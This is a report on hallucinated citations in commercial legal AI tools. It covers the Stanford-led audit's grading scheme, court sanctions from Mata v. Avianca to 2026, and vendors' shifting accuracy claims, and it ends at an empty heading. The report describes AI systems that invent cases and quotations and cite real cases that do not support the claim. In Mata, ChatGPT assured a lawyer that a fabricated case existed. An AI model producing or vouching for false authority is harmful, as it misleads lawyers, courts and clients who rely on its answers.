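# False Citations and Misplaced Confidence in Commercial Legal AI Tools

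## What counts as a false legal authority?

Commercial legal AI tools are research products that answer legal questions in ordinary prose and cite sources for their answers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the parent company of Westlaw), which have long dominated American legal research, released such products between October 2023 and January 2024, and startups such as Harvey sell others. Some of the answers cite false authority, which means either a decision that no court issued or a real decision that does not support the point it is cited for. The problem became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which lawyers filed decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic audit of the specialist products, conducted in 2024, which found false or wrongly sourced statements in 17% to 33% of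 responses, depending on the product.

An invented case is plainly a false authority. A real case can be one too, and understanding why starts with how courts use earlier decisions.

### Why lawyers cite, and what binds a court

In the United States, a common-law country, judges follow earlier decisions on the same question, a practice known as *stare decisis*. Much of the law therefore exists only in past decisions, and a lawyer who tells a judge what the law is has to show where it comes from. A citation does this by naming an authority, which is a source a court may rely on, such as a judicial decision, statute, regulation or court rule.

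A court must follow the decisions of higher courts that cover its territory. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) sets out the rules for students at Georgetown's law school. The federal courts have three levels. The 94 district courts hold trials. Above them are 12 regional courts of appeals, usually called circuits, and a specialized Federal Circuit that hears patent appeals. The Supreme Court is at the top. A district court in North Carolina must therefore follow the Supreme Court and the Fourth Circuit. A decision of the Sixth Circuit, whose territory includes Ohio, is only persuasive there, which means the judge may adopt its reasoning or ignore it. District court decisions don't bind any other court.

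A court of appeals normally sits in panels of three judges, but the full court may sit together ("en banc") on an important question, and its ruling then binds later panels. A court can depart from its own past decisions, unlike those of higher courts, but it gives them considerable weight and needs some reason beyond mere disagreement to do so. The states run separate systems, usually with trial courts, appeal courts and a supreme court. Federal district and circuit decisions do not bind state courts, though the US Supreme Court has final authority on federal law in all courts. A court's name does not reliably show its rank. The Court of Appeals, for example, is an intermediate court in Virginia and the highest court in New York. Secondary sources, such as textbooks and articles, never bind a court, according to Scalia Law's *First Year Legal Research Guide*.

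Not every sentence in a binding decision is binding. The traditional view is that the authority lies in the holding, the legal point the court decided. Judges also recount facts, set out each side's arguments and make remarks that the result does not depend on, known as dicta. The Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* (2025) explains that lower courts must follow higher courts' holdings but may choose whether to follow their dicta. Telling the two apart is often difficult, and eminent judges disagree about it. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, describes a continuing debate among courts and scholars over which parts of a decision carry its authority. A lawyer can also avoid an unwelcome holding by showing that the new case's facts differ enough. Schafer (2018) points out in *Federal Law Federal Courts and Binding and Persuasive Authority* that "unpublished"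 opinions do not bind in most circuits, even when they come from the court of appeals itself.

A decision can also lose its force. A higher court may reverse it on appeal, a later decision in a different case may overrule it, or a legislature may rewrite the statute it interpreted. In 2022, for example, the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and its "undue burden" test for abortion laws in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. A decision is "good law" if none of these things has happened to it. *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides*, a study in the journal *Judicature*, found that overruling by a court reduces later citations to a case considerably more than an override by the legislature does. Courts can therefore continue to cite decisions that have been displaced.

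Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that shows how later decisions have treated a case. The best known are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. According to UNM Law's *MSL Introduction to Legal Research*, a red flag in KeyCite means that a case is no longer good law for at least one of its points, and a yellow flag means that it has some negative history but has not been reversed or overruled. A red-flagged case may therefore still be good law on the point a lawyer needs. A University of San Diego guide for students describes the flags as a help in identifying weaknesses, not a substitute for analysis.

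### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a function from a prompt, which is the user's input, to a response. The model builds the response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets these probabilities by adjusting billions of numerical parameters on a body of text that, for the largest models, approaches the size of the internet. A setting called temperature controls how the model selects tokens. At zero, the model in theory always takes the most likely token, and at higher settings the output varies more. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model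 gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches a collection of documents, such as a publisher's database of cases and statutes, for the few that look most relevant. It does this by matching keywords or comparing numerical representations of meaning. It then passes these documents to a language model along with the user's question, and the model uses both to write its answer. Magesh and colleagues liken this to an open-book exam. If a user asks for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, a model working alone can use only what it learned in training, while a RAG system looks the case up in a legal database and gives the model the record that contains the date.

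### Sorting the answers

A legal AI tool's answer can be right while its source is wrong, so Magesh and colleagues grade the two separately, starting with the answer. They count a response as correct if it is factually right and relevant, even if it answers only part of the question, and as incorrect if it contains any false information. If the tool declines to answer or produces something irrelevant, they record a refusal.

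They then check whether the correct responses are grounded. A response is grounded if its key statements cite relevant legal documents that support them. It is misgrounded if the key statements misinterpret the source they cite or cite one that does not apply, and ungrounded if they cite nothing. The two grades determine the overall label. A response is accurate if it is correct and grounded, incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded, and hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

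The sample question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) that it does.

| Sample answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right exists, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| The right exists, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
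| The right exists, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No such right exists in the United States | Incorrect | Not applicable | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not applicable | Incomplete |

The *Obergefell* answer and the *Miranda* answer reach the same true conclusion, so a grader who checked only conclusions would pass both. But *Miranda* is the 1966 decision about the warnings police must give suspects before questioning them. A lawyer who copied that answer into a brief would wrongly tell a judge that *Miranda* settles the law of marriage. The uncited answer gets the milder label because it asserts nothing false, although the lawyer still has to find the authority.

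The labels are correct only as of a given date. The Advocate's *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks* (2026) reports that *Obergefell* has survived a recent attempt to overturn it. Christianity Daily's *Justice Samuel Alito Says Dobbs Required “Courage”* (2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito told CBS News in the fall of 2026 that the Court was unlikely to reverse it. If the Court did overrule *Obergefell*, the first answer in the table would become a hallucination even though its text had not changed.

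"Grounded" has a looser meaning in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it keeps to the documents the model received, even if they are irrelevant to the question. Suppose the search returns a Texas case for a question about Ohio law and the model summarizes it faithfully. A computer scientist could call the result grounded, but Magesh and colleagues call it misgrounded because they grade the search and the writing together, as a lawyer would experience them.

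Applying these labels takes legal judgment, so the team tested whether someone else would apply them the same way. A fourth evaluator, working only from the written criteria, relabeled 48 responses and agreed with the original overall label 85.4% of the time. That is good agreement for this kind of work, though the labels differed on about one response in seven. The team also concedes that groundedness may be a matter of degree, since even an overruled case can be a useful starting point for a lawyer.

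### Invented text and real sources

Fabricated authority includes invented quotations and provisions as well as invented cases. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, class nonexistent quotations with nonexistent cases and statutes, and observe that a source may exist while the quotation or the specific provision does not. The lawyers in *Mata* filed both invented cases and invented quotations. Dahl and colleagues recall an incident in which ChatGPT produced a dissent in *Obergefell* by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had joined the majority. In the 2024 audit, Westlaw's tool attributed a paragraph about deadlines to Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, which contains no such paragraph. An answer like this is incorrect under the scheme, and therefore hallucinated, even though the case or rule it names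 is real.

An invented case is the quickest of these errors to catch, because a database search for the citation returns either nothing or a different case. To catch an invented quotation, the lawyer has to search the opinion's text. A misgrounded citation can pass both checks, because the case exists and any quotation from it may be accurate. Magesh and colleagues point out that to find this error, the lawyer has to open the source, read and understand it, assess its authority and compare it with the statement it is supposed to support. For this reason, they consider such errors potentially more dangerous than outright fabrication.

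Sometimes reading the cited case is not enough either. In a trial query before the audit, Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis product, answered a question about abortion law by applying the undue burden test from *Casey*, which *Dobbs* had already overruled. The answer linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and had not been overturned. *Reynolds* appeared in the list of sources with a favorable Shepard's symbol. A lawyer who opened the link and looked at the symbol would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was the status of *Casey*, not of the linked case.

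Taranukhin and Shwartz construct a similar trap from a court rule. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool could answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, a real rule that does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake would only make the user file sooner than necessary. The opposite mistake, giving 60 days in a case between private parties, could make someone miss the deadline and lose the chance to appeal.

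### What "hallucination-free" can mean

Whether errors like these count as hallucinations depends on the definition, and Dahl and colleagues note that none is universally accepted. They distinguish three uses of the word. A response may conflict with the prompt, for instance by misdescribing an opinion that the user pasted in. It may depart from the model's training text, which a lawyer looking for a novel argument might welcome. Or it may conflict with the facts of the world, which in law means misstating the law. Dahl and colleagues study only this last kind, which they regard as the one a lawyer cannot tolerate.

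Companies that sell the tools have used "hallucination" in other ways. According to Magesh and colleagues, one Thomson Reuters executive seemed in a 2024 interview to limit the term to invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another had defined it in a December 2023 press release as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". If that phrase means only that each link opens a real legal document, it can be true of a tool that often gives false answers. The *Miranda* answer would meet that standard, and so, as Magesh and colleagues object, would a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question.

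The auditors also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia, written by a different judge, Leonie Brinkema. The citation was hallucination-free by LexisNexis's definition, but the answer was false. The broader definition is more useful for legal work because a judge who follows the link will then read the case.

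Taranukhin and Shwartz would go further and drop the single label. They propose testing each consequential claim in an answer for what they call legal warrant: the authority must exist, apply in the relevant jurisdiction, be current, have the legal status that the answer gives it, and support the claim. Most of these tests separate the possible causes of a "misgrounded" citation, so a grader can record whether it failed because the case came from the wrong state or because a later court overruled it. They tried the method on 18 answers that they wrote by hand. This trial shows that a grader can separate the failures, but it doesn't measure how often each one occurs in commercial products.

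## How have courts responded since Mata v. Avianca?

American judges have mostly treated false citations from AI as a lawyer's failure to check a filing, which they punish under rules that predate language models. Penalties range from a public reprimand to the loss of the client's case. Following the pattern set in *Mata*, judges often weigh a lawyer's conduct after someone questions the citations as heavily as the citations themselves.

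### What happened in Mata

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case. It argued that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs claims from international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline.

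In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed Schwartz's research from his testimony and chat history. Schwartz worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a "super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused) under the convention. The response supported the argument but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, "specific holdings" and "more cases", and ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. In the prompts Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether the argument was right.

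Schwartz wrote the brief, but he was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had checked the style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases and the few they found did not support the points made. The court searched for the missing cases and could not find them either. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and LoDuca and Schwartz sent more text from ChatGPT.

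One of these documents, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was presented as an Eleventh Circuit decision, but that court's clerk confirmed that it was not authentic. It begins as a claim over the death of a Mr. Varghese, becomes a different Mr. Varghese's claim about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. It also contained misgrounded citations to real cases that have nothing to do with the bankruptcy rule at issue. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

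Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. The answer was that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave the court two accounts of this exchange. In his May 25 affidavit, he presented the answer as an assurance that had misled him. In his June 6 declaration, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the case was invented, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion.

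The contradiction mattered because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself. In New York's federal courts, a judge who does so must find subjective bad faith, and carelessness is not enough. A lawyer acts in bad faith by knowingly making a false statement, or by seeing a high probability that it is false and deliberately not checking. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. He had also told the court that ChatGPT "supplemented" his research, when he had found nothing anywhere else. LoDuca had sworn to statements he knew nothing about, and had lied about a vacation to get more time.

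Judge Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He noted that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief in March.

### The rules that judges apply

Federal trial courts mainly use Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to sanction false citations. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. As Castel reasoned, an invented opinion is not existing law. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending a false citation can breach it again. A firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, and the penalty may not exceed what deterrence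 requires. If the opposing party asks for sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper.

Rule 11 fits fabricated citations better than misgrounded ones, because a lawyer cannot defend citing a nonexistent case as an aggressive reading of it. In Mata, Judge Castel quotes an appeals court's statement that "merely incorrect legal statements are not sanctionable" under the relevant part of the rule. A lawyer who cites a real case for more than it holds may therefore avoid sanctions, unless the law clearly rules out the argument or the lawyer has misrepresented the case.

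Courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their own process, which Castel used as an alternative basis. A federal statute, section 1927, lets them charge a lawyer for costs caused by dragging out a case unreasonably and vexatiously. Appeals courts have their own rules. The Fifth Circuit has relied on appellate Rule 46(c), which covers "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the Sixth Circuit used Rule 38, which covers frivolous appeals, in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) against two Tennessee lawyers whose filings contained more than 24 fake citations.

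Each state also imposes professional duties on its lawyers. The duty of competence requires the skill and preparation that the work demands. The duty of candour forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or to leave one uncorrected. The duty of supervision makes senior lawyers responsible for putting proper controls in place. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied all three duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee advised lawyers to review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court, and told managers to set clear policies on using such tools. It also suggested that a tool designed for legal practice may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. Lawyers have reason to use that allowance sparingly, given the error rates that Magesh and colleagues measured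 in such tools. The opinion is advisory, and the states enforce their own rules.

Some courts have considered rules specifically for AI. The Fifth Circuit drafted one that would have made lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. After public comment, the court dropped the proposal, concluding that existing rules were enough. But one state has since changed its court rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

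### From a reprimand to a suspension

The Seventh Circuit's response was relatively mild in *Dec v. Mullin*, decided on March 30, 2026, and published by FindLaw. An immigration lawyer's brief cited two nonexistent cases and an invented quotation. She denied using AI, said she had presumably pasted the passage from an older brief, and apologized. The judges found this plausible, partly because the errors were few and mostly supported an undisputed point. They publicly admonished her but took no further action. If her account is right, lawyers who never use AI can still spread fabricated citations by copying from older briefs.

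Six weeks earlier, the Fifth Circuit had fined a lawyer $2,500. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single reply brief. Most of the quotations were attributed to real cases, which Elrod observed is now often how the problem appears. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The court searched the free databases she named, found none of the quotations there, and concluded that she had drafted much or all of the brief with AI and checked nothing. Elrod wrote that a more candid answer would probably have led to a lesser penalty.

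Fines vary considerably even within one circuit. In May 2026, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (Konnath, 2026) reported that an Indiana federal judge had rejected a recommended $7,500 sanction and imposed $2,000, citing recent Seventh Circuit guidance. Within two weeks, the Seventh Circuit fined an immigration lawyer $5,000 over two briefs "riddled with" ChatGPT fabrications (Sawicki, 2026, *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*). Courts can also make firms pay. Loudon (2026) reported in July that a New York state appeals court had ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm to pay $2,500.

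A judge can also remove the lawyer from the case. The federal court in Arizona did this in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security* (January 13, 2026), when it struck the brief and revoked the lawyer's *pro hac vice* status, the permission that lets an outside lawyer appear in a particular case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists the decision in his public database of such cases. A court can also refer the lawyer to the bar, which regulates lawyers and decides on any discipline. Georgia's Court of Appeals did so in *Tolbert v. State* (January 22, 2026), where the faults included false quotations and reliance on an overturned case.

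Affable Avenue lost *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in the same Manhattan court as *Mata*, after its lawyer, Steven Feldman, repeatedly cited nonexistent cases. In June 2025 Feldman filed a brief that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. Judge Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that Feldman, when ordered to explain himself, filed a florid response about the scribes of Ashurbanipal. He contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*, using a quotation that does not appear in *Mata*. The court traced it to an article on a law firm's website. The judge warned him in writing, but three weeks later he proposed a new brief that cited another nonexistent case.

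On February 5, 2026, Failla entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. In passages quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), she explained that Feldman had run his citations through AI programs instead of reading the cases, and that repeated warnings had not stopped him. Under a 1962 Supreme Court decision, a client is bound by its lawyer's actions. According to the blog, Affable's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

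Failla also let the lawyer who had exposed the errors apply for his fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who uncovered the lawyer's false AI citations. The judge had already imposed a case-ending sanction over them. The description matches *Flycatcher*. Opponents who miss the errors may not recover fees. The ABA Journal reports that in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court imposed a $10,000 sanction but refused fees to the other side, which seemed to have learned of the fabrications only from the court's order.

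So far, courts have tended to suspend lawyers only for misconduct that went beyond false citations. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal judge asked for the four cases, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. But the complaint against her covered five client matters, one of which had ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment. She had also not paid an earlier $7,500 federal penalty for the false citations. The case does not show that the false citations alone would have led to an indefinite suspension.

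The leading English decision, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), dealt with two matters. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases. In the other, a claim against Qatar National Bank, the solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found grounds to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to begin them, and warned that the worst conduct of this kind could amount to the crime of perverting the course of justice.

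### What the count of cases can show

Charlotin's database held 149 decisions in early June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 by mid-May 2026. The latest figure is second-hand, from the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026), which reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on October 12, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. That total is plausible because it implies about five additions a day since May, the same pace as between December and May, and up from about three a day in the second half of 2025.

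Many of the people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers. Of the 50 most recent decisions in a January 2026 copy, 28 involved people representing themselves, 21 involved lawyers and one involved a prosecutor. Those decisions cover only a fortnight, so they give only a rough share, but Elrod's count is consistent with it. In February 2026, when the database held more than 900 cases worldwide, she counted 239 by lawyers in the United States.

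Heavy penalties such as default judgments and suspensions make news because they are rare. In the same 50 decisions, courts gave 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants just a warning. Only four of the 21 lawyers received just a warning, but many of the other entries record an order to explain or no sanction at all.

The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. The number of cases could rise because more people use the tools, because users check the output less, or because judges and opposing parties look harder for errors. eDiscovery Today doubts the last explanation, reasoning that better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. Better detection would reveal those older cases only if someone rechecked old briefs, however, and courts seldom have a reason to do that.

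It also leaves out every error that no court noticed and wrote about. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and, with some exceptions, finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. Opposing parties sometimes miss false citations, as the government's lawyers did in *Dec* and the respondents did in *Noland*. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka* (January 2026), the court did not determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations, and Charlotin's checking software then found at least two.

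The errors that courts catch are probably the ones that are easier to detect. All but three of the 50 entries include at least one fabricated case, and only two involve reliance on an overturned decision. A simple search exposes an invented case, so the pattern may reflect which errors judges can find more than which errors the tools make.

Only three of the 50 entries name a particular product, two of them ChatGPT and one Bloomberg Law. The rest record that the court inferred the use of AI or did not identify the tool. Decisions that trace a false citation to software sold to lawyers, such as the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), are therefore a small and unrepresentative part of the record.

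## What did vendors promise, and what do they disclose?

In 2023 and 2024, vendors of legal research tools told lawyers that drawing on trusted databases had largely or entirely solved the problem seen in *Mata*. Their marketing has since become more careful. But the only overall accuracy figure that either LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters appears to have published for a research product dates from June 2024, and outsiders cannot check it.

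### The claims of 2023 and 2024

The startup Casetext launched an AI assistant for lawyers, CoCounsel, on March 1, 2023. According to Thomson Reuters' *From capability to confidence*, Casetext had first put every feature through thousands of internal tests. In a 2023 post quoted by Magesh and colleagues, Casetext claimed that CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext that August for $650 million.

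Thomson Reuters was just as confident. In the company's *Generative AI Insights from Joel Hron*, an interviewer asked Hron, an AI executive there, whether its use of ChatGPT would produce fake citations like those in *Mata*. He answered "No", but then said only that retrieval "helps us reduce errors". In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research* (December 2023), Erik Lindberg, a Westlaw product director, said of ChatGPT's hallucinations, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". He also advised checking the sources behind every result. By February 2024, another executive was saying that retrieval cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

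LexisNexis made a narrower promise when it announced Lexis+ AI in October 2023 with "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Jeff Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer for North America and the UK, explained in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that a citation without a link is one the company could not validate against its own data. The promise therefore left out unlinked citations, the ones most likely to be invented. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 social media post reporting that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025, and they treat it as some evidence that the tool fell short of even this narrow promise. LexisNexis could still say it had kept the promise if those citations had no links.

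LexisNexis also told customers that "our promise is not perfection" in the same post that made the "100% hallucination-free" claim. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen wrote that no vendor's generative AI tool could be completely accurate.

### How the wording changed

LexisNexis later rewrote that post without changing its date. The new version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), drops "hallucination-free" and promises that linked citations are "verified and reliable". The British version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations* (LexisNexis), promises only that "all results have linked legal citations".

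By May 2025, LexisNexis was promoting Protégé, a newer assistant within Lexis+ AI, as a way to reduce hallucinations. In *No Surprises*, Wellen (2025) says lawyers can trust their legal AI to get it right because its citations are "real, verifiable" and linked to their sources. She defines a hallucination as a fabricated citation, case or fact, which does not clearly cover misgrounded citations, where the source is real but does not support the claim. She gives no error rate.

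Thomson Reuters has also become more cautious. In May 2025, it stated that no AI system is "entirely free from the possibility of inaccuracies" (Thomson Reuters, 2025). Three months later it launched Deep Research, a feature of CoCounsel Legal that plans and carries out research in several steps. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2025) reports that Deep Research highlights citations that may be hallucinated and helps users check them against Westlaw's data. The highlighting suggests that the company has not eliminated such citations.

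In early 2026, Thomson Reuters marketed CoCounsel Legal with the claim that it "dramatically reduces hallucination risk". The company's post *Beyond chatbots* supports its case mainly with adoption figures, including use by 85% of the 100 largest American law firms, and calls this "validation through demanding scrutiny". But a firm can buy a tool because it saves time, or because its lawyers already use Westlaw, without knowing how often the tool is wrong. The post also suggests four questions for firms to ask when choosing a product, none of which is about its error rate.

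In April 2026 the company began describing the next version as "fiduciary-grade", referring to the duties of loyalty and care that professionals such as lawyers owe their clients. Artificial Lawyer's *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer ‘Fiduciary-Grade’ Legal AI* (2026) welcomed the effort but said accuracy is clearly not "done".

### The one published accuracy figure

A Stanford-led audit found Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research accurate on 42% of the audit's questions. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied in 2024 that internal tests showed "approximately 90%" accuracy. In the reply, published by Thomson Reuters, he said the tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreement.

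That is a sensible way to grade, but Dahn did not publish the questions, the answers or the grading criteria. He does not say whether his test passed correct answers that cited the wrong source, which the audit would have failed. If it did, part of the gap between the two figures comes from different grading standards.

Dahn's other explanation was that the audit included types of questions that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and that their results do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. They were testing the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved hallucination, and hard questions are fair for that purpose. They also point out that only the vendors know what customers ask. Outside researchers therefore can't build the test that Dahn says would be representative unless a vendor shares its data.

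Even if the 90% figure is right, a 10% error rate is far above "nearly zero". *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) reported in August 2024 that customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions to AI-Assisted Research. At that rate, about 150,000 answers would have contained an error.

In the same article, Dahn argued that a single percentage hides large differences in harm. He considered a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer to be low risk, because a lawyer who reads the cited case will notice. The auditors hold nearly the opposite view. The disagreement is about whether lawyers read what they cite. Dahn assumes they do, but the sanctions cases show that some do not. He conceded that answers that are wrong throughout are harder to catch, since checking the cited sources "does not always resolve the issue".

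Dahn also wanted the industry to say "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because people often use "hallucinations" only for fabrications. His view here is closer to the auditors' than to LexisNexis's. He added that lawyers would have to check every answer even if errors fell to 1%.

LexisNexis has not given a comparable number. Pfeifer told Artificial Lawyer in May 2024 that the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination" than the audit had found, but he did not give the rate. About a week later, the company was using the audit in its marketing piece *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which advertised that Lexis+ AI had given accurate answers more than three times as often as a Thomson Reuters product.

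Thomson Reuters has published newer benchmark figures, but they are for a model rather than a research product. In the summer of 2026 it introduced its own language model, Thomson, and compared it with one of Google's Gemini models, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026). The company first used the model to review large sets of documents, and says it chose this task partly because it has "a clear, measurable accuracy standard" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Good results on document review would be weak evidence of how well a system answers open-ended questions of law, where it has to find the right authority before it can describe it.

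### Obstacles to outside testing

Researchers can automatically send thousands of questions to a general model such as GPT-4. LexisNexis's 2023 terms of service prohibited this, so Magesh and colleagues had to paste their questions into a chat window one at a time. They say access to products from startups such as Harvey is even more restricted.

Access to Westlaw's tool was the most contentious issue. Thomson Reuters refused the team's three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, which it was selling to law firms but had not made generally available to universities. The team instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's practical guides rather than its case database. When the first results came out in May 2024, Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong product. Emily Colbert, who managed Ask Practical Law AI, wrote in Thomson Reuters' *AI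 on Trial* that it was designed to decline questions that the guides do not cover. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also called it unfair to compare the product with Lexis+ AI.

The criticism was reasonable, but Thomson Reuters had kept the researchers from using the right product. Colbert wrote that the company gave them access in the days before publication, after seeing a draft, while Magesh and colleagues say they got it after the first release. The researchers then tested AI-Assisted Research and included it in the final article.

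Thomson Reuters also asked researchers to set benchmarks and definitions "in partnership with those working in the industry". Vendors know how customers use their products, but Magesh and colleagues warn that company-led evaluations of facial recognition and hiring software missed serious problems. They would prefer professional bodies or other independent parties to run the tests.

In February 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published an independent evaluation of legal AI tools on tasks such as summarizing documents. Thomson Reuters took part, but LexisNexis opted out. Vals had planned to include legal research but moved it to a separate study. Vendors that had signed up for the research portion later withdrew, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

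The research study, published in October 2025, covered three smaller legal products and ChatGPT. LawSites reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not opted in and did not say why. vLex, another large provider, agreed to enter its Vincent AI but then withdrew, saying the benchmark "was not designed for enterprise AI tools". The study therefore has no results for the tools most American lawyers are likely to encounter, though this does not show that the missing products would have done badly. Thomson Reuters had called in 2024 for "third-party evaluation of real-world use", and its undated page *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* still recommends independent benchmarks to firms choosing a tool.

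Outside results also go out of date quickly. LexisNexis released a second-generation assistant in late April 2024, just as the audit's testing ended, and said it addressed many of the problems. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's review in LLRX, advises reading the audit with caution because Protégé and the current CoCounsel came later. Their later release is a good reason not to apply the 2024 rates to today's products, but it doesn't show that the new rates are low. The review also quotes a blog's complaint that the vendors answered the audit with internal data they have not made public.

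### Regulators and liability

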